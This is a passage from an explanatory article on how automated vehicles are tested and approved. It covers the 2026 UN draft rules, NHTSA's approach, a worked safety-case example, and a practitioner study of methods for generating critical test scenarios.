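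The duty to show that a simulator is credible matters because one error in it can affect thousands of runs. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the real one at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the earlier cut-in formula gives a required gap of 21.6 m for the simulated car and 26.3 m for the real one. Any cut-in with a gap between those distances passes in simulation but ends in a crash on the road. Comparing the simulator with a few braking runs on a track would reveal the error.

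In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The law firm Sidley adds in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance figure. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but the manufacturer doesn't have to show, at a stated confidence, that its failure rate is below a number in the rules. Approval is therefore not statistical certification, although a manufacturer can offer a failure probability as evidence.

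### Who chooses the scenarios

The manufacturer still chooses some scenarios for its own tests, which it reports in the safety case, and the assessor chooses others to confirm the results.

An annex to the rules helps the manufacturer choose by listing how other road users may behave. It describes animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, an advocacy group proposed adding animals to the formal definition of road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters postponed the question to a later meeting. Any such list requires decisions like this about what to include.

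The drafters have also been writing guidance, which explains the rules without adding obligations. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date for a refined version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the spring proposals for that guidance included these points:

- The manufacturer can judge its coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule. A footnote accepts that none of these is enough alone.
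- For tests of the fallback response, which is what the system does when it can't carry on driving, the manufacturer should explain why it chose its scenarios and why it ran that many. The revision removed a reference to statistical methods for judging the sample size.
- The assessor can base confirmatory tests on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests can take place in simulation, and they can go up to or beyond the edge of the operational design domain.
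- If the system is in a collision during testing, the manufacturer has to analyse the cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

An assessor with this freedom could catch faults that a published list misses. The planner with two braking profiles passed all 27 listed cut-ins but crashed at a gap of 35 m. An assessor who read in the system description that the planner changes profile at 4.5 m/s² would have good reason to test just below that value, and the manufacturer could not have tuned the car to that test beforehand. Catching the fault this way depends on a skilled assessor and an honest, detailed description. A different assessor might pick another gap and approve the car.

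### An older rule with three listed conflicts

UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping rule with three scenario types (cut-in, cut-out and a braking vehicle ahead), relies more on listed scenarios. Because every manufacturer is tested on the same conflicts, authorities can compare results easily and manufacturers know what they have to achieve.

A short list of tests is easier to defend for lane keeping than for a robotaxi, because a car that stays in its lane never has to turn across traffic or pull out around a delivery van. The 2026 rules cover a wider range of vehicles and roads, which is probably one reason the drafters moved away from fixed tests.

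Countries can still add their own tests. According to UNECE, China's representative told the drafters in January that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions.

### The position in the United States

Countries that joined the 1998 agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation should start adopting all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it can't has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The American vote for the regulation therefore did not create a federal approval scheme.

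NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a process, announced on 10 March 2026, to set the agency's own performance standard for self-driving systems. By law, a federal safety standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, and NHTSA adds that its test procedures must also be objective. A safety case judged by an expert seems unlikely to meet that condition, so the United States may rely more on fixed tests than the UN rules do. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the government is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standard.

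The United States has dropped a proposal for a more case-based scheme. In December 2024, NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme of evaluation and oversight. Applicants would have needed independent assessments of their safety processes, according to NTEA's summary, *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

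For now, federal oversight works mainly through existing vehicle standards, exemptions from them, and action after crashes. On 30 July, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy robotaxis that don't meet parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility. The agency can widen or change the permitted operations as the technology develops. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received 517 mandatory reports of alleged crashes involving self-driving systems. By July 2026, its follow-up under the revised reporting order had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

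Crash reports can reveal dangers that no test list included, but only after a vehicle has encountered them on the road. NHTSA was still consulting on the wider rules in November. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a workshop for early December on regulatory considerations and exemptions.

### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a manufacturer claims that, on dry motorways, its current software will have fewer than one cut-in crash per 10 million miles. It offers three kinds of evidence:

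| Evidence | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario suite | The car passed all 1,000 listed cut-ins | Nothing about untested values or how often each cut-in occurs |
| Rare-event simulation | An estimated one crash per 50 million miles | The traffic model or the simulator may be wrong |
| Road driving | No cut-in crash in 6 million miles | Rules out only rates above one per 2 million miles, at 95% confidence |

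The suite does not give a crash rate, and the fleet has driven only a fifth of the road miles needed. The claim therefore depends on the simulation, and it holds as long as the true crash rate is no more than five times the simulated rate. The road record is a weak check on the simulation because, even if the true rate were one crash per 5 million miles, twice the limit, the fleet would still have a 30% chance of driving 6 million miles without a crash.

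The manufacturer can strengthen the argument by checking the simulation against a more common event. Suppose the simulation predicts 600 hard stops after cut-ins in 6 million miles, but the fleet logs contain 1,800. The simulation then underestimates hard stops by a factor of three. If it underestimates crashes by the same factor, the true rate is about one per 17 million miles and the claim still holds. But crashes may depend on something that hardly affects hard stops, such as the cameras detecting a motorcycle late. A good safety case therefore states the assumption that both errors are the same size, so that the assessor can challenge it.

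If the scenario suite and the rare-event simulation use the same simulator, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A simulator that overestimates how well the car brakes would make both results too favorable, and only track or road tests would expose the error.

Monitoring can later supply some of the missing evidence. After another 24 million miles without a cut-in crash, the road record alone would support the claim at 95% confidence. If the manufacturer updates the software before then, it needs to justify counting the miles driven before the update.

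### Weak evidence and dependence on the manufacturer

A common worry about safety cases is that a neat structure can hide weak evidence. In the example, a diagram that puts a suite, a simulation and road miles under one claim would make the claim look well supported, although most of it depends on an untested assumption about crashes and hard stops. Larger cases have more such assumptions. If a claim needs ten independent assumptions and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A reader who checks them one at a time could find each convincing and still be too confident in the claim.

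The objection is a good reason to ask for numbers and for a statement of what would prove each assumption wrong, but a weaker reason to return to a list of passed tests. Such a list depends on many of the same assumptions without requiring anyone to write them down, such as that the simulated car brakes like the real one and that results at tested gaps also hold at untested ones.

The assessor's dependence on the manufacturer is harder to overcome. The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, writes the claims, chooses most of the scenarios, collects the data after approval and usually owns the simulator. Under the draft guidance, neither the manufacturer nor an outside test organisation needs accreditation to the international standard for testing laboratories.

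Confirmatory tests are a good check on whether a manufacturer reported its results correctly. Suppose it reports that its system passed every scenario in a large collection, when the system actually fails one in ten. An assessor who repeats 50 scenarios chosen at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false pass. But 50 repeats are far too few to verify a low failure rate. If all 50 pass, the assessor can rule out only a failure share above about 6% of the collection. Random repeats also can't reveal what the collection leaves out.

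Reporting after approval also has gaps. A self-driving car that can't continue should reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder, and manufacturers have to report when it fails to do so. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, they don't have to report when a car stops in an unsafe place. The drafters also list remote assistance among the topics the first version omits, although a remote assistant's wrong answer has already sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

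The drafting group has another three years to work on such matters. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology. That seems the right way to read an approval. It means a competent outsider has examined the manufacturer's reasons, which is useful, but how useful depends on how freely that outsider can choose tests and inspect raw data. Independent assessment of the kind AV STEP proposed would have helped.

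### What suites and fuzzing contribute

Fixed suites and fuzzers have a strong place in this process, because they do several jobs that safety cases and road miles do badly.

A scenario suite can set a minimum level of competence that every manufacturer must meet. Passing a driving test doesn't show how often a person will crash, but the examiner can fail anyone who drives through a red light. Gross incompetence also shows up quickly. A system that fails one time in five at an ordinary pedestrian crossing has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. Authorities can refuse approval because of a single avoidable failure in an everyday situation, without estimating how often it happens.

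Fixed suites also make it easier to compare cars. Two safety cases may use different claims, simulators and traffic models, so an outsider can't easily tell which car is safer. If both cars run the same scenarios with the same oracle, as in Euro NCAP's programme, their results are at least comparable on those scenarios.

Developers probably get the most from a fixed suite when they update their software. Suppose the old version passed 970 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 972. The new version may have fixed 14 old failures but introduced 12 new ones. Because each scenario starts the same way in every run, engineers can pick out those 12, rerun them to exclude chance failures, and look for what the update broke. Waymo's August 2025 update introduced a regression of this kind, which caused its cars to pass stopped school buses.

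Fuzzing then finds faults that the listed scenarios don't cover. At DriveFuzz's average of 150 seconds per run, one simulator completes 1,000 runs in about 42 hours without endangering anyone. Each confirmed fault shows the developer what to repair, suggests a new scenario for the suite, and may expose a false assumption in the safety case. The failures the fuzzer finds don't have to be representative of traffic to be useful in these ways.

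### What engineers at one carmaker can use

Researchers have proposed many ways to find dangerous scenarios, but developers have to fit them into existing tools. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established car company to find out which methods the company could use. The practitioners proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five of the practitioners rated these for importance and urgency. They gave the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5, to how end-to-end designs change testing and how to argue that tests of such a system are complete. The credibility of simulators came next at 4.2.

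Song and colleagues searched 1,389 papers and found 17 that directly addressed the top two questions. Sixteen of those describe ways to generate critical scenarios. The practitioners' responses to seven of the methods show what they valued and what held them back:

| Method | Response | Obstacle or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CCTest calculates the hardest cases a car can still handle | Highly valuable, and in line with current work | None reported |
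| CoCoMagic searches for cases in which two software versions behave differently | Could support regression testing | Only initial feedback |
| Subset simulation estimates a failure probability in stages | Company already uses similar techniques | Too many dimensions |
| AutoFuzz mutates scenarios and learns which ones to try next | Promising | Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely change |
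| SafeMVDrive generates videos of dangerous traffic | Promising | Too many components to integrate easily |
| MORLOT learns to change the surroundings until the car breaks a requirement | Hard to interpret | May produce unrealistic scenarios |
| UniAda alters pixels to mislead the driving network | Doubtful | Real cameras may never record such changes |

CCTest takes much the same approach as Li and colleagues' autopilot tests. The practitioners liked it because differences between systems show most clearly near the limit of what is physically possible. CoCoMagic extends regression testing beyond a fixed list of scenarios. It changes a scenario in a way that should have a predictable effect, for example by adding fog, which should not make the car drive faster. It then looks for changes that one software version handles as expected but the other doesn't.

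The practitioners consistently valued realism, but they didn't dismiss every strange-looking test. In one of the 16 papers, researchers add a pattern to a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt to confuse the driving system. The practitioners found this highly relevant because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians partly or entirely.

AutoFuzz shows that a useful method can go unused for reasons unrelated to its quality. If a company's scenarios are mostly recordings and its simulators can't run thousands of variations, engineers have to rebuild their tools before they can try the method. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods, since each paper reports results on its own systems and scenarios.

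This is one company's view, and its practitioners judged the methods from presentations rather than by using them. Their needs may differ from those of a robotaxi operator with its own large simulator. Even so, the search found only one paper on the completeness of testing. That paper's method, SAFR-AV, selects driving skills such as lane changes, finds real examples of each, and learns which speeds and distances occur together to generate plausible variations. The company already does similar work, but its practitioners still had no settled way to choose a coverage target, measure progress towards it, or say what reaching it would mean for safety.
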